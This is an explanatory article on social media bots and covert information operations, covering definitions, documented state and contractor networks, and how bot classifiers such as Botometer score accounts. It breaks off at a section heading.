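# Bots in online information operations and their effect on the marketplace of ideas

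## What is a bot, and what is an online information operation?

A social media bot, or social bot, is an account on a platform such as X (Twitter until 2023), Facebook or Instagram that uses software to do some or all of its posting, sharing or liking. An information operation is an organised, covert effort to shape public debate. Governments, political parties and private firms run such operations, mostly through accounts that misrepresent who is behind them, usually to make a message look more popular, independent or local than it is. Bots and information operations overlap only in part, because people run many of the accounts in these operations by hand, and many bots do harmless things such as posting weather reports.

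Four questions about a suspicious account are easy to confuse: whether software operates it, whether it coordinates with other accounts, who controls it, and whether it had any effect. Answering one does not answer the others. In *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, Thomas, Grier and Paxson (2012) counted 25,860 fraudulent Twitter accounts that sent 440,793 tweets in an attempt to disrupt political conversation in Russia after the December 2011 parliamentary election, but they could identify whoever was responsible only as "an unknown attacker".

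### Bots, trolls and fake accounts

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of a bot. *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) uses a wide one, "accounts controlled partly or fully by software". Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017) reviewed 103 papers in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* and found that some count any account run by an algorithm, others count only accounts that imitate a human being, and a few define bots as adversaries. The wide definition is the better starting point because researchers should investigate whether an account fools anybody rather than assume it in the definition.

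The word "bot" also has older meanings unrelated to social media. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) lists several, including the crawlers that index pages for search engines and home computers that malware has hijacked to send spam. The often-repeated estimate that bots produce more than half of all web traffic mostly covers crawlers and similar programs, so it doesn't show how many of the accounts arguing about an election are automated.

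In information operations, a troll is a person paid or directed to post under a false identity. Internet slang also uses the word for anyone who provokes strangers for fun. Some researchers prefer the term "sockpuppet" for the account a troll uses. A fake account is any account that misstates who is behind it, whether software or a person runs it. A troll's account is therefore fake even though it isn't a bot, and bot accounts aren't necessarily fake.

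Many accounts fall between full automation and none. An early and widely used definition, quoted by Gorwa and Guilbeault, describes the "cyborg" as a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot". Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether this should include a person who schedules tweets through an ordinary tool, or a BBC account that tweets automatically with occasional human oversight, but they have no firm answer. *Exploring social bots* (2024) doesn't have one either, and calls setting a threshold "complex". Operators can also combine automation and human work deliberately. *Social Bots* (2017) describes a hybrid design in which software builds each account's network of followers and manages what it posts, while people write the words. Such a network costs less than a large team of human trolls and behaves more convincingly than simple scripts.

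It helps to set automation against honesty about who is speaking, and to place some ordinary cases on both scales.

| Case | Who does the work | Honest about who is behind it? | What to call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weather account that posts forecasts and declares itself automated | Software | Yes | A bot |
| A broadcaster's news feed that posts on a schedule | Journalists write, software posts | Yes | A part-automated account, so a bot in the wide sense |
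| A person on a payroll who poses as a local voter | A person | No | A troll, with a fake account |
| A covert network of automated accounts that pose as citizens | Software | No | Bots that are also fake accounts |

A rule against automation would remove the weather account but not the paid troll, while a rule against false identity would generally remove the paid troll and the covert network but not the weather account. Much of the research literature sorts bots by motive instead. Of the 103 papers that Stieglitz and colleagues reviewed, 52 used the word "malicious" for some bots, and researchers usually class news and weather bots as benign. But motive is harder to observe than a false name, and people disagree about which political motives are malicious.

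One newer arrangement is hard to place in the table. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which an app sends supporters ready-made messages to post under their real names. A language model (software that generates text) words each message to match the supporter's own style. No account is fake and none need be automated, but the audience doesn't know that a single organiser prompted all those apparently separate opinions. Honesty about identity therefore has to cover whether people are posting independently, as well as their names.

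### "Bot" as an accusation

In everyday speech, people ignore most of these distinctions. Gorwa and Guilbeault note that American and British commentators used "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably when writing about the 2016 US election, and that many Polish speakers use both "troll" and "bot" to mean manipulation, whether or not it is automated. Academics also misuse the term "bot". In one 2017 experiment, the "bots" were accounts that the experimenter operated by hand.

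The word "bot" has drifted further, and now often means little more than "person I disagree with". Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected about 22 million English-language Twitter replies containing the word, from 2007 to 2022, and trained a classifier that identified more than 9 million of them as accusing someone of being a bot. Up to 2016, the words most closely associated with "bot" included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017, they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". In the early years, people drew the accusation by posting repetitive greetings or follow-me messages, but in 2021, thirteen of the twenty largest clusters of tweets that provoked it concerned political debates.

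Assenmacher and colleagues also used Botometer, a popular program that scores how bot-like a Twitter account appears, to check 13,638 accounts that at least two users had accused of being bots. Accounts accused before 2017 scored high, and those accused later scored much lower on average. Botometer makes many mistakes, so the drop doesn't prove that the later targets were human. But together with the change in vocabulary, it is good reason to treat an accusation of being a bot as evidence about the accuser's mood.

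The confusion can be useful to people in power. Gorwa and Guilbeault cite the Vietnamese government, which pressed Facebook to remove "false accounts" that had voiced anti-government views.

### What makes an operation an operation

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) defines influence operations, another name for information operations, as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience". This definition covers any operator and both true and false messages. It also covers attempts to persuade people, to stir up those who already agree, or to distract people from an unwelcome story, which can succeed without changing anyone's mind. The audience may be foreign or domestic. In 2020, for example, Facebook suspended fake personas that posted about Brazilian politics and that it linked to Brazilian lawmakers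 and President Jair Bolsonaro.

Platforms use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". In 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, described it as groups of pages or people working together to "mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019) wrote that the content is usually not the problem. Most of what these campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political speech if it came from the people it seemed to come from.

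An information operation does not have to spread false information. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a set of probably inauthentic X accounts that used the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, to make comments and images about electricity prices and data centres. The accounts posted these alongside links to legitimate news stories on the same subject. Readers who followed the links would have found accurate information, but the accounts gave a false impression of who was sharing it and why.

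Gleicher presented enforcement based on behaviour as neutral action that does not depend on who the operators are or what they say. But the same policy reserves the harshest penalties for foreign operators and governments, so identity matters once Facebook has found the deception. The terms "coordinated" and "inauthentic" pose a deeper difficulty. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020) quotes the legal scholar evelyn douek, who argued that coordination and authenticity "are not binary states but matters of degree". Advocacy groups, for example, routinely give their members suggested wording, and companies time their posts to suit the ranking software. At present, the decision about where organising ends and manipulation begins rests mostly with the platform.

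Facebook's definition has also changed. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the current policy of Facebook's parent company, applies the term only where "adversarial threat actors" use false identities in sophisticated ways. Kunst and colleagues, drawing on Rogers and Righetti, point out that this excludes much heavily coordinated activity by openly identified groups. Counts of Facebook's removals from 2019 and 2026 therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

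### Why early reactions matter

Fake accounts can aim at software as well as at readers. Most large platforms no longer show posts simply in order of time. When a user opens the app, the ranking system gathers a pool of candidate posts and estimates, for each one, how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, share it or linger on it. In simplified form it then computes

score = (weight for likes × chance of a like) + (weight for replies × chance of a reply) + (weight for shares × chance of a share) + …

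and puts the highest scores at the top. The company chooses the weights. The estimates draw on the user's own history and, commonly, on how other people have reacted to the post so far, and this last input is the one an operator can tamper with. A ten-minute-old post has almost no record. Fifty likes from fake accounts may then be most of what the system has to go on, and if they lift the post into real users' feeds, real likes can carry it further. The same fifty likes on a post that already has 40,000 would barely register. Lists of trending topics, which pick up sudden bursts of posts on one phrase, have a similar weakness. None of this is guaranteed to work, since platforms discount reactions from accounts they distrust and real users may scroll straight past. But it explains why operators bother to buy or build accounts that never write a word and only press "like".

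The marketplace of ideas is the view that opinions are best tested by competing openly for acceptance. Its best-known legal statement is Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Abrams v. United States* (1919). Listeners judge opinions partly by who is speaking and how many others seem to agree, and information operations fake these signals.

### From 2010 to 2026

Gorwa and Guilbeault date one of the first political uses of social bots to a 2010 special election in Massachusetts, when a small network of automated accounts smeared one of the candidates on Twitter. The flood of tweets in Russia came the next year. *Dissecting a Social Botnet* (2016) traced the growth of another network, which tweeted about the Syrian civil war. The researchers had found it by chance while studying something else.

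The operation that made the subject famous relied heavily on people. The Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg with links to the Russian government, reportedly employed hundreds of staff to post under invented profiles. Around the 2016 US presidential election, it bought advertising aimed at American voters, and Goldstein and colleagues recount that its accounts posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists. Whether any of this changed votes is a separate question.

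Under pressure from Congress, the platforms began to publish what they removed. Gleicher (2018) lists Facebook's first announcements under the new label, from 32 pages and accounts in July 2018 to 559 pages and 251 accounts in a single batch that October. In the year to October 2019, the company took down more than 50 networks. In August 2019, Twitter disclosed 936 accounts that it tied to a Chinese state-backed operation against the Hong Kong protests, along with a spam network of some 200,000 more (Newcomb, 2019). Platforms often gave outside researchers the removed posts. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of such operations between 2019 and 2024.

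That figure comes from *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* by DiResta, who helped run the observatory's work and is a party to the dispute that followed. On 26 October 2022, Twitter released data on six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Elon Musk bought the company the next day. Within months, congressional investigators and writers working from internal Twitter documents were arguing that contact among platforms, researchers and government agencies amounted to censorship, a charge DiResta rejects. Whether or not they were right, most of the cooperation ended. Twitter closed its free data access for academics in April 2023, and the company, renamed X, had largely withdrawn from the industry's information-sharing by early 2024. The observatory also shut down, which DiResta attributes to political pressure.

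In August 2026, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta calls this the company's first public takedown in years, although Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that it was unclear at the time whether X would remove the accounts. In October, X suspended 13,000 accounts with alleged links to Iran, China and Russia ahead of the November midterms, according to Sunil's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (2026).

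## How do states, parties and firms use automated accounts?

Networks of false accounts work in much the same way whoever runs them. Operators acquire accounts, give them identities, post content, amplify it, and replace whatever platforms remove. The clearest public example is a Russian bot farm (a large set of accounts run through one piece of software) that American, Dutch and Canadian authorities exposed in July 2024. The US Justice Department (2024) said it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts, many of them posing as Americans. According to the department, RT, Russia's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, developed the farm, and the FSB, the country's security service, operated it.

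CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm*, which draws on the search warrants, reports that RT's deputy editor-in-chief proposed the bot farm's software to the outlet's leadership as a way to reach people beyond its television broadcasts. RT approved it, and less than a year later the FSB moved the work into a new private intelligence organisation.

### Building a network and keeping it alive

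Operators first have to pass the checks at registration. X sends a code to a new user's email address. RT's developers used addresses on two domains they controlled, so software could collect and enter each code without anybody opening an inbox. The American broadcaster VOA reported that 922 of the accounts used one domain and 46 the other. Relying on two domains made the network vulnerable. An FBI official wrote in an affidavit that losing them would keep the operators from passing X's checks and from registering new profiles with those addresses.

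Other operators take over existing accounts. Spamouflage, a network that the New York research firm Graphika attributes with high confidence to Chinese state-linked actors, has used both hijacked and fake accounts since at least 2019, according to Axios' *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* (2024). In October 2026 Graphika flagged a supposed blog about Philippine culture, with over 200,000 followers, that had switched to pro-China posts and divisive material about the United States. Graphika could not tell whether somebody had hijacked the account or the original owner had sold or lost it, ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reported. Either way, the new operator gained a large following without having to build it.

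RT's software, Meliorator, created fake identities. Its control panel had one tab for "souls", the invented people, and another for "thoughts", the things those people would do. According to the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with Dutch and Canadian agencies, the operator chose an archetype and the software filled in any missing details, including location, politics and biography.

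The farm's accounts with full profiles, AI-made portraits and short political biographies did most of the posting. Others had little more than a username and mainly liked what others had already shared. These would have needed less realism, since few people inspect the profiles behind a like. The farm built its most convincing accounts from data collected by a web crawler, with no AI-made material. These accounts built up activity and followers before repeating disinformation from both bots and ordinary users.

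The software also made the bots less conspicuous. Most of the accounts they followed had more than 100,000 followers, so a new follower would hardly stand out. The bots could answer direct messages but generally didn't, because a conversation would have required replies in real time.

An operator planted and amplified content by picking a prepared scenario, and the software then posted, liked, shared or commented as one persona or a whole group. The software therefore handled registration, profiles and routine activity, while people chose the archetypes and scenarios. It is less clear who wrote the posts. The FBI says the software could compose messages to suit each persona, but the only two sample posts in its affidavit shared videos of Vladimir Putin, one about the borders of Eastern Europe and one justifying the invasion of Ukraine. The farm could make accounts automatically but was still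 far from producing content that Americans wanted. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* notes that one of the two accounts had 23 followers.

Platforms remove accounts constantly, and persistent operators replace them. Graphika's October 2026 findings include an X account that appears to have replaced a removed Spamouflage account. Operators also repurpose existing accounts. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) describes one that began posting in Korean in March 2023 under the brand of a "patriotic" pro-China outlet. Late that year, the account switched to English, took the name "Common fireman", added pictures of the US flag and started posting almost exclusively about American politics.

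Operators can move to another platform if one becomes too hostile. In the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, researcher Josh Goldstein describes propagandists moving to services unwilling or unable to track them. Meliorator worked only on X, but its code already contained references to Facebook and Instagram.

Operators usually use a network of accounts in several ways at once. Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Operations in Social Networks*, sorted 80 foreign operations aimed at elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024 by the methods recorded in intelligence reports. Nearly all (97.5%) introduced their own messages. About 64% flooded the conversation with low-quality or conflicting material, 42.5% tried to make content spread further, and 30% harassed opponents. Only six of the 80 relied on a single method. The sample covers only detected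 and reported foreign operations around votes. It excludes parties' domestic networks and campaigns against exiles between elections, so harassment in particular may be more common than the figures suggest.

### Making a message look popular

The simplest use of false accounts is to make content look more popular than it is. This works because ranking software and readers both give weight to other people's reactions. States often use this method to promote their own official media, which the McCourt School's interview calls "inauthentic amplification". The broadcaster is open about being state-run, but the audience that seems to like its stories is fake. RT's near-empty accounts were well suited to this.

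In 2022 reporters posing as agents for an African client asked Team Jorge, a covert Israeli group that sold election interference, for a demonstration (Andrzejewski, 2023, *Team Jorge*). The reporters proposed the hashtag #RIP_Emmanuel, after an emu that had become an internet star that summer, and the group tried to make it trend by using fake accounts to spread a rumour that the bird had died. The reporters then traced the hashtag to the accounts that had pushed it, and linked those accounts to some 20 earlier campaigns on almost every continent.

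The false story about an emu's health was a clever test because it was harmless and could be traced as it spread. It proved that the accounts existed and acted together on command. It is weak evidence about whether they can persuade people, since few people have a settled opinion about an emu's health.

The group also automated much of its work, using a platform called AIMS to manage its accounts. AIMS set up profiles with stolen photographs and, in the latest version, wrote posts. When the group's leader typed in a few keywords and asked for ten negative tweets about the government of Chad, AIMS produced them in twelve seconds. People still chose the target and the tone and ran the accounts in batches.

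### Burying a subject

A network can also make a subject harder to follow without persuading anyone. Readers will look through only so many posts under a hashtag, so enough irrelevant or contrary posts will push the useful ones out of sight. The flood of tweets after Russia's 2011 election worked this way. A more recent case comes from Sudan, where the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023.

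*Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan*, a report from the University of South Carolina, documents three networks on X with a total of more than 27,000 fake accounts. The accounts posted in Arabic, English, Persian, Turkish and French, and mostly promoted Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) and positions close to those of the United Arab Emirates. In late October 2025, the RSF captured the city of El Fasher in an assault that United Nations investigators later said bore the "hallmarks of genocide". The accounts then pushed hashtags that presented events there as recovery and a return to normal.

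The accounts posted in bursts and moved from one hashtag to the next in sequence, a pattern well suited to getting hashtags onto trending lists. The cheerful posts could have done damage simply by filling the screen of someone searching for news of the city, even if that person didn't believe them.

In one network, a small coordinating core directed thousands of accounts that posted heavily but rarely conversed, with separate cells for different countries. Another network used accounts to reply to real users with AI-generated or AI-assisted text, which obstructs discussion more actively than broadcasting does. Repeated slogans and nearly identical biographies exposed the AI accounts.

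The evidence is much better on what the accounts posted than on what effect the posts had. The report acknowledges that effects are hard to demonstrate where there is little reliable polling. But if the aim was to keep attention off a massacre for some days, a poll of changed opinions would not show whether it succeeded. Messages that favour the Emirates also do not prove that the Emirates ran the accounts. The army uses propaganda too, and the report concentrates on the RSF partly because of the risk of further atrocities and partly because the evidence was easier to get.

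Such accounts have been around long enough for people in the region to name them. They are called "electronic flies" in the Gulf and "electronic chickens" in Sudan.

### Silencing critics

Harassment targets one person or a small community rather than a mass audience. An exile who gets hundreds of hostile messages after every post may decide to stop posting. The messages can have this effect even if nobody else reads them and the accounts sending them are unconvincing. Harassment is therefore much easier than persuasion for a network that posts a lot but has few real followers.

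Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told the Associated Press in October 2026 that the Spamouflage network was "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" and had no chance of swaying a real political conversation. He thought it was more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts very often attack and harass members of the Chinese diaspora as part of Beijing's wider effort to silence views it dislikes.

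Other findings fit this judgement. Graphika counts the Chinese virologist Yan Limeng among the network's most frequent and consistent targets. Graphika's *Same Schmitz, Different Day* also cites a *Guardian* report that a coordinated online effort against China's opponents has targeted Hong Kong exiles in Britain. When Tibetan exiles elected representatives to their administration in India in February 2026, pro-China accounts posted about the vote in two languages, according to Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* (2026). OpenAI found that the Chinese operators who wrote about American data centres also produced material aimed at overseas Chinese.

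None of this measures how many people fell silent. People who stop posting leave no record of what they would have written, and they may have had other reasons to stop. Linvill's view deserves weight as the informed opinion of someone who has tracked the network.

It is also uncertain how much of Spamouflage is automated. Most of its accounts are crude, with generic names and little personality, and they share one another's posts in a coordinated way across more than 40 platforms. Either software or a person working from a list could do this. The better evidence of human work comes from a small part of the network whose accounts have tried to pass as American.

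### Posing as local citizens

Politicians pay particular attention to their own voters, and the RT bot farm tried to exploit this. CyberScoop reports that its bots pretended to live in the home districts of candidates for US federal office, replied to the candidates' posts, and argued against American support for Ukraine. A candidate who believed them would have had a false picture of local opinion, even if no voter ever saw the replies.

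Spamouflage has put more manual work into its impersonations. In 2024 Graphika identified 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok that claimed to belong to Americans, or to campaigners for peace and human rights, who were frustrated with US politics. The accounts criticised Joe Biden, Donald Trump and later Kamala Harris, without consistently supporting any candidate. Their general message was that the United States was in decline.

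Whoever ran the accounts made some effort to give them private lives. One supposed anti-war activist stopped posting for three weeks in 2023, then returned and said that a "depression relapse" had led to doctor's orders to go out and relax. But a self-described journalism student with "no home in America" once posted the Chinese for "hydro bill hydro bill", then deleted it. Mistakes like this most likely come from a person at a keyboard. The supposed activist also set up an X community called "NO WAR", which attracted 25 members, 11 of them from the group of 15. A post announcing the community carried an automatic caption in Chinese, which suggests that the operator was using the site or a computer in that language.

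An X account that first posed as a New York military veteran later posed as a 29-year-old Trump supporter, and then as a 31-year-old Republican influencer in Florida with a news brand called the Harlan Report. On TikTok, the brand put large captions over footage from real American news outlets, and one video mocking Biden had 1.5 million views. Those views don't show that the video affected votes, and Graphika treats it as a rare exception among accounts that otherwise got very little attention. Still, the operators did best when they repackaged genuine American footage and joked about a subject that Americans were already joking about.

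For the 2026 midterms, Graphika found that four accounts with a history of Spamouflage activity were boosting personas that posed as Trump supporters. The approach has hardly changed since 2024, and Linvill still has a low opinion of it.

### Laundering an invented story

Narrative laundering hides the source of a false story by passing it through intermediaries. Operators do this because a story with an obvious Russian source will persuade few people in the West. Researchers divide the process into placement, layering and integration, by analogy with money laundering. Placement is the first appearance of the story. In layering, other outlets and accounts repeat it, each citing the one before. In integration, real people and publications with no part in the scheme pass it on as news.

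Planting false stories in foreign news outlets is a method older than the internet. In the 1980s the Soviet Union planted a fake letter in an Indian newspaper blaming the United States for creating the AIDS virus. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian 'narrative laundering'* compares this with a false 2023 story that Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery and got a sales employee fired. The story appeared on the website of *The Nation*, an established Nigerian newspaper, and on other African news sites. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren traced it to Russian operators. Readers who later saw it attributed to an African newspaper would have had little reason to suspect a Russian source.

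The same researchers connect that campaign's methods to a Russian operation now known as Storm-1516, active since 2023. According to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*, its stories begin with a video of a supposed whistle-blower or citizen journalist on a newly created channel. Websites disguised as news outlets then publish the story to make it look credible. Michigan Public (2024) mentions one that posed as a nonexistent San Francisco television station. Finally, influencers and sympathetic accounts spread the story to a large audience, in the hope that somebody prominent will repeat it.

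Public figures sometimes repeat a disinformation network's stories, which completes the laundering of those stories. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that JD Vance, now the US vice-president, repeated one of the network's stories. Whether such repetition changes anyone's beliefs is a separate question.

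Storm-1516 relies mainly on influencers, some of them paid, rather than on bots. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* found that when Storm-1516 targeted Moldova's 2025 election, a few of the accounts spreading its articles were fakes posing as individuals and journalists, but some of the key amplifiers were real pro-Russian influencers. Fan accounts for famous people, including Ivanka Trump, also passed the material to millions of followers. People invent the stories and do most of the promotion, but AI has helped to produce the content. The operators have used it to make videos, and Clemson's researchers found entire fake news sites that it had helped to build.

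Bot detection works poorly against Storm-1516 because the operation relies mainly on real influencers posting under their own names, which breaks no rule against fake accounts. A platform could delete every automated account the operation uses without affecting those influencers.

The French government had counted 77 of the operation's campaigns by May 2025, according to the Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025). DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 campaigns against Armenia alone, with made-up stories ranging from assassinations to marriage scandals. Linvill calls the operation "IRA 2.0" because of its links to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Internet Research Agency. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, also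 connects it to people from Prigozhin's circle and to a possible officer of Russian military intelligence.

Russian troll factories have invented journalists, and Russian state-linked media have embedded tweets from them as evidence for stories. The broadcasters then appear to be quoting independent witnesses.

### The pro-Western network

Most published cases involve Russia, China or Iran, partly because of where platforms and researchers have looked. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted the United States and its allies to audiences in the Middle East and Central Asia. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, found that the accounts criticised Russia, China and Iran, and that some posted against extremism. They used fake people with AI-generated faces, sham news outlets, online petitions and attempts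 to start hashtag campaigns, nearly all of which had already been seen in operations by American adversaries.

The vast majority of posts got a few likes or retweets at most, and about four in five of the covert accounts had 1,000 followers or fewer. Software generated the accounts' portraits, and the posting was coordinated, but the public findings do not show how much of it was automated.

Only some of the removed accounts had an acknowledged link to the US military. These belonged to news sites that openly disclosed sponsorship by a military command and descended from a programme that US Special Operations Command started around 2008 to publish news for foreign readers. Some of these successor sites disclosed the sponsorship on their "About" pages but not clearly on their social media profiles. The removed accounts also included covert personas and sham outlets, which disclosed no sponsorship.

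Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, and Meta named the United States. Covert accounts also shared links to the openly sponsored sites. But anyone can share a link, and *U.S. Influence Operations* (DiResta and Perrino, 2022) states that the researchers could not establish a strong connection between the open and covert activity. The joint investigation therefore named no operator. *The Washington Post* then reported that both companies had earlier approached the Pentagon about fake accounts they believed were linked to the military, and that the Pentagon had ordered a review of its clandestine online work. This evidence makes military involvement very likely, but it does not establish which command or contractor ran which accounts or sites.

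According to DiResta, officials worried that fake people could damage American credibility even when the information they spread was true.

DiResta (2026), in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, traced seven newer websites that appear to continue the military's news programme. The sites carry a vague notice about US government funding and seem to have replaced fake supporters with paid advertising. Posts from their main X accounts had more than 67 million views in total. One of the sites, the Latin American outlet *Entorno Diario*, averaged roughly 247,000 views per post across 227 Spanish-language posts, while its English counterpart, with similar content, averaged 18.

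X has no comprehensive public archive of advertisements, so paid promotion there is inferred from that gap and from views that jumped and then collapsed. Google's records are firmer evidence. They show that General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor on the original programme, was advertising all seven sites, but they don't establish who controlled the content.

The articles were mostly accurate. DiResta found that about 70% of the recovered *Entorno Diario* articles mentioned China, and none appeared to show its role in Latin America favourably. Real users replied, argued and asked X's chatbot whether claims were true, but DiResta found only one user across the whole network who correctly identified American government funding. A state can therefore use advertising to reach far more people than the 2022 fake accounts did, without running bots, and still leave its audience unsure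 who is behind the content.

### Firms for hire

Governments and politicians often prefer to hire contractors to run automated accounts. Contractors already have accounts ready to use, and the client can deny involvement if platforms find the accounts. Team Jorge is the best-known example, partly because its leader was eager to demonstrate what it could do.

OCCRP, which took part in the undercover project, says in *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* that reporters connected more than 1,700 Twitter accounts to 21 campaigns. They also confirmed that the group could get into private messages. During a demonstration, its leader sent the text "11" from a Kenyan political adviser's Telegram account but failed to delete the recipient's copy, and the reporters found the recipient. Only the group's word supports its claim to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns and succeeded in 27. The leader, whom reporters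 identified as Tal Hanan, denied wrongdoing.

A sales pitch is weak evidence of effectiveness, but it can indicate how much labour an operation needs. One member said that a single operator could handle 300 profiles. At that rate, the roughly 30,000 profiles in the group's catalogue would need 100 operators, which is consistent with the group's claim to employ at least 100 people. If those figures are roughly right, automation made each worker far more productive, but the group still needed a large staff.

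The network's accounts served very different customers, most of whom remain unknown. Some accounts attacked a British health agency that was investigating a laboratory over 43,000 false negative Covid tests. Others defended a former Mexican investigator wanted over the handling of the disappearance of 43 students. The laboratory's owner denied any link to the group, and the investigator's lawyer denied that her client was responsible for any such campaign. A network that works for whoever pays has no consistent politics, so it is harder to guess the client from the content.

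The group also offered a service closer to laundering stories through real news outlets. Its leader boasted of placing stories on French television and played a clip from the news channel BFM TV in which a presenter read a brief item about sanctions on Russia hurting yacht builders in Monaco. The channel suspended the presenter and opened an inquiry. The presenter said the item had come through an intermediary and that he might have been tricked. Fake accounts had shared the clip, but its value came from having a real journalist read the item on a real channel.

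Contractors work for both governments and political groups. DiResta notes that OpenAI linked the data-centre campaign to a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. In the United States, contractors have included Rally Forge, a marketing firm that ran accounts for conservative groups.

### Parties and people in it for the money

A ruling party uses automated accounts to make its support look larger and more independent than it is. It has less need than a foreign operator to hide its nationality. *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* notes coordinated networks in Turkey that promote the governing AKP and nationalist messages, and extensive bot operations in Egypt against dissidents and journalists. The Egyptian case is an example of state activity more than party activity, though the difference can be slight where one government has long been in power.

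In June 2020 Twitter disclosed 7,340 accounts that it tied to the youth wing of Turkey's AKP and described as fake and compromised. The network combined party workers, invented supporters and the stolen accounts of real people. Outsiders have difficulty telling which posts were sent by software, and a party has volunteers who can do by hand what a foreign agency would have to automate. The same difficulty applies to the Brazilian personas that Facebook linked to lawmakers in 2020. Some of the people who post in support of a party are real supporters, even when the party has told them what to post.

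Other operators run pages for a share of the advertising income, and they post about politics because angry political posts attract a lot of attention. They don't need to persuade readers or care who wins, and they can drop a cause as soon as another pays better. Networks in Kosovo, for instance, have run Facebook pages for American audiences. Software can copy and schedule such posts cheaply while a person tracks which subjects do well.

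It is often impossible to tell from the posts whether the motive is money or politics. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports a *New York Times* count of at least 304 TikTok accounts in 2026 on which AI-generated people praised Trump and attacked the "radical left". The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026) describes an Instagram account featuring a lifelike AI-generated female soldier, pictured beside Trump, that gained nearly a million followers before the platform suspended it. Nobody has established who created these characters, or whether they wanted votes, advertising money or a chance to sell things to the followers later.

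## How well can anyone tell a bot from a person, and how many are there?

Outside researchers can't see who or what is operating an account, so they have to infer it from the account's profile, posts and followers. Most use a bot classifier, a program that compares an account with examples of known bots and known people. The most popular is Botometer, a free public service from Indiana University. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026) reports that hundreds of scientific papers have used it, so its mistakes affect much of what people believe about bots in politics.

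### How a bot classifier works

Builders of bot detectors start with accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". Labelling by hand is slow, so they also buy fake followers, copy lists of self-declared bots, or set up decoy accounts to attract spammers. Some of the resulting labels are doubtful. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) point out that the largest group of "bots" in Botometer's training data came from a study of spammy accounts from 2009 and 2010. That study called the accounts "content polluters" and never claimed that software ran them.

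The program then turns each account into a list of numbers, called features. Botometer uses more than 1,000, according to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026). Some describe the profile, such as the account's age or whether it still has the default picture. Others measure the gaps between posts, the words and emotional tone of the text, or the account's connections to other accounts. The most useful features vary with the type of bot. According to *Social Bots*, a 2024 handbook chapter by Botometer's builders, accounts advertising products tend to use a lot of adjectives, while purchased followers stand out because they follow so many accounts.

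Next, the program learns which combinations of features separate the labelled bots from the labelled people. Botometer does this with a large set of decision trees, each a chain of yes/no questions that ends in the label "bot" or "human". The raw score is the share of trees that label the account a bot. A score of 0.7 means that 70% of the trees classify the account as a bot, not that it has a 70% chance of being one. Users confused the two so often that the builders changed the display to a scale from 0 to 5.

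Turning a score into a probability requires an assumption about how common bots are in the first place. Bayes' rule gives the connection:

P(bot given score) = P(bot) × P(score given bot) / [P(bot) × P(score given bot) + P(human) × P(score given human)]

Botometer's estimate of the probability that an account is a bot depends partly on a guess about what share of all accounts are bots. Suppose a particular score is three times as common among bots as among people. If half of all accounts are bots, an account with that score has a 75% chance of being one. If 15% are bots, the chance falls to 35%, and if 5% are, it falls to 14%. Botometer's builders assumed 15%, the top of a range that some of them had estimated in 2017 with an earlier version of the program.

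Counting bots requires a cut-off score, and there is no standard one. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) averaged its results over cut-offs from 2.5 to 4 on the five-point scale, and classed 48.5% of Twitter users who endorsed cancer misinformation as bots. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025) required a score above 0.9 out of 1 on two Botometer measures, and classed 44 of 5,493 accounts that had copied Indian misinformation (0.8%) as bots. The two studies looked at different groups of users, so the cut-off may not explain the whole gap, but both percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the cut-offs used.

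### Why high test scores don't carry over

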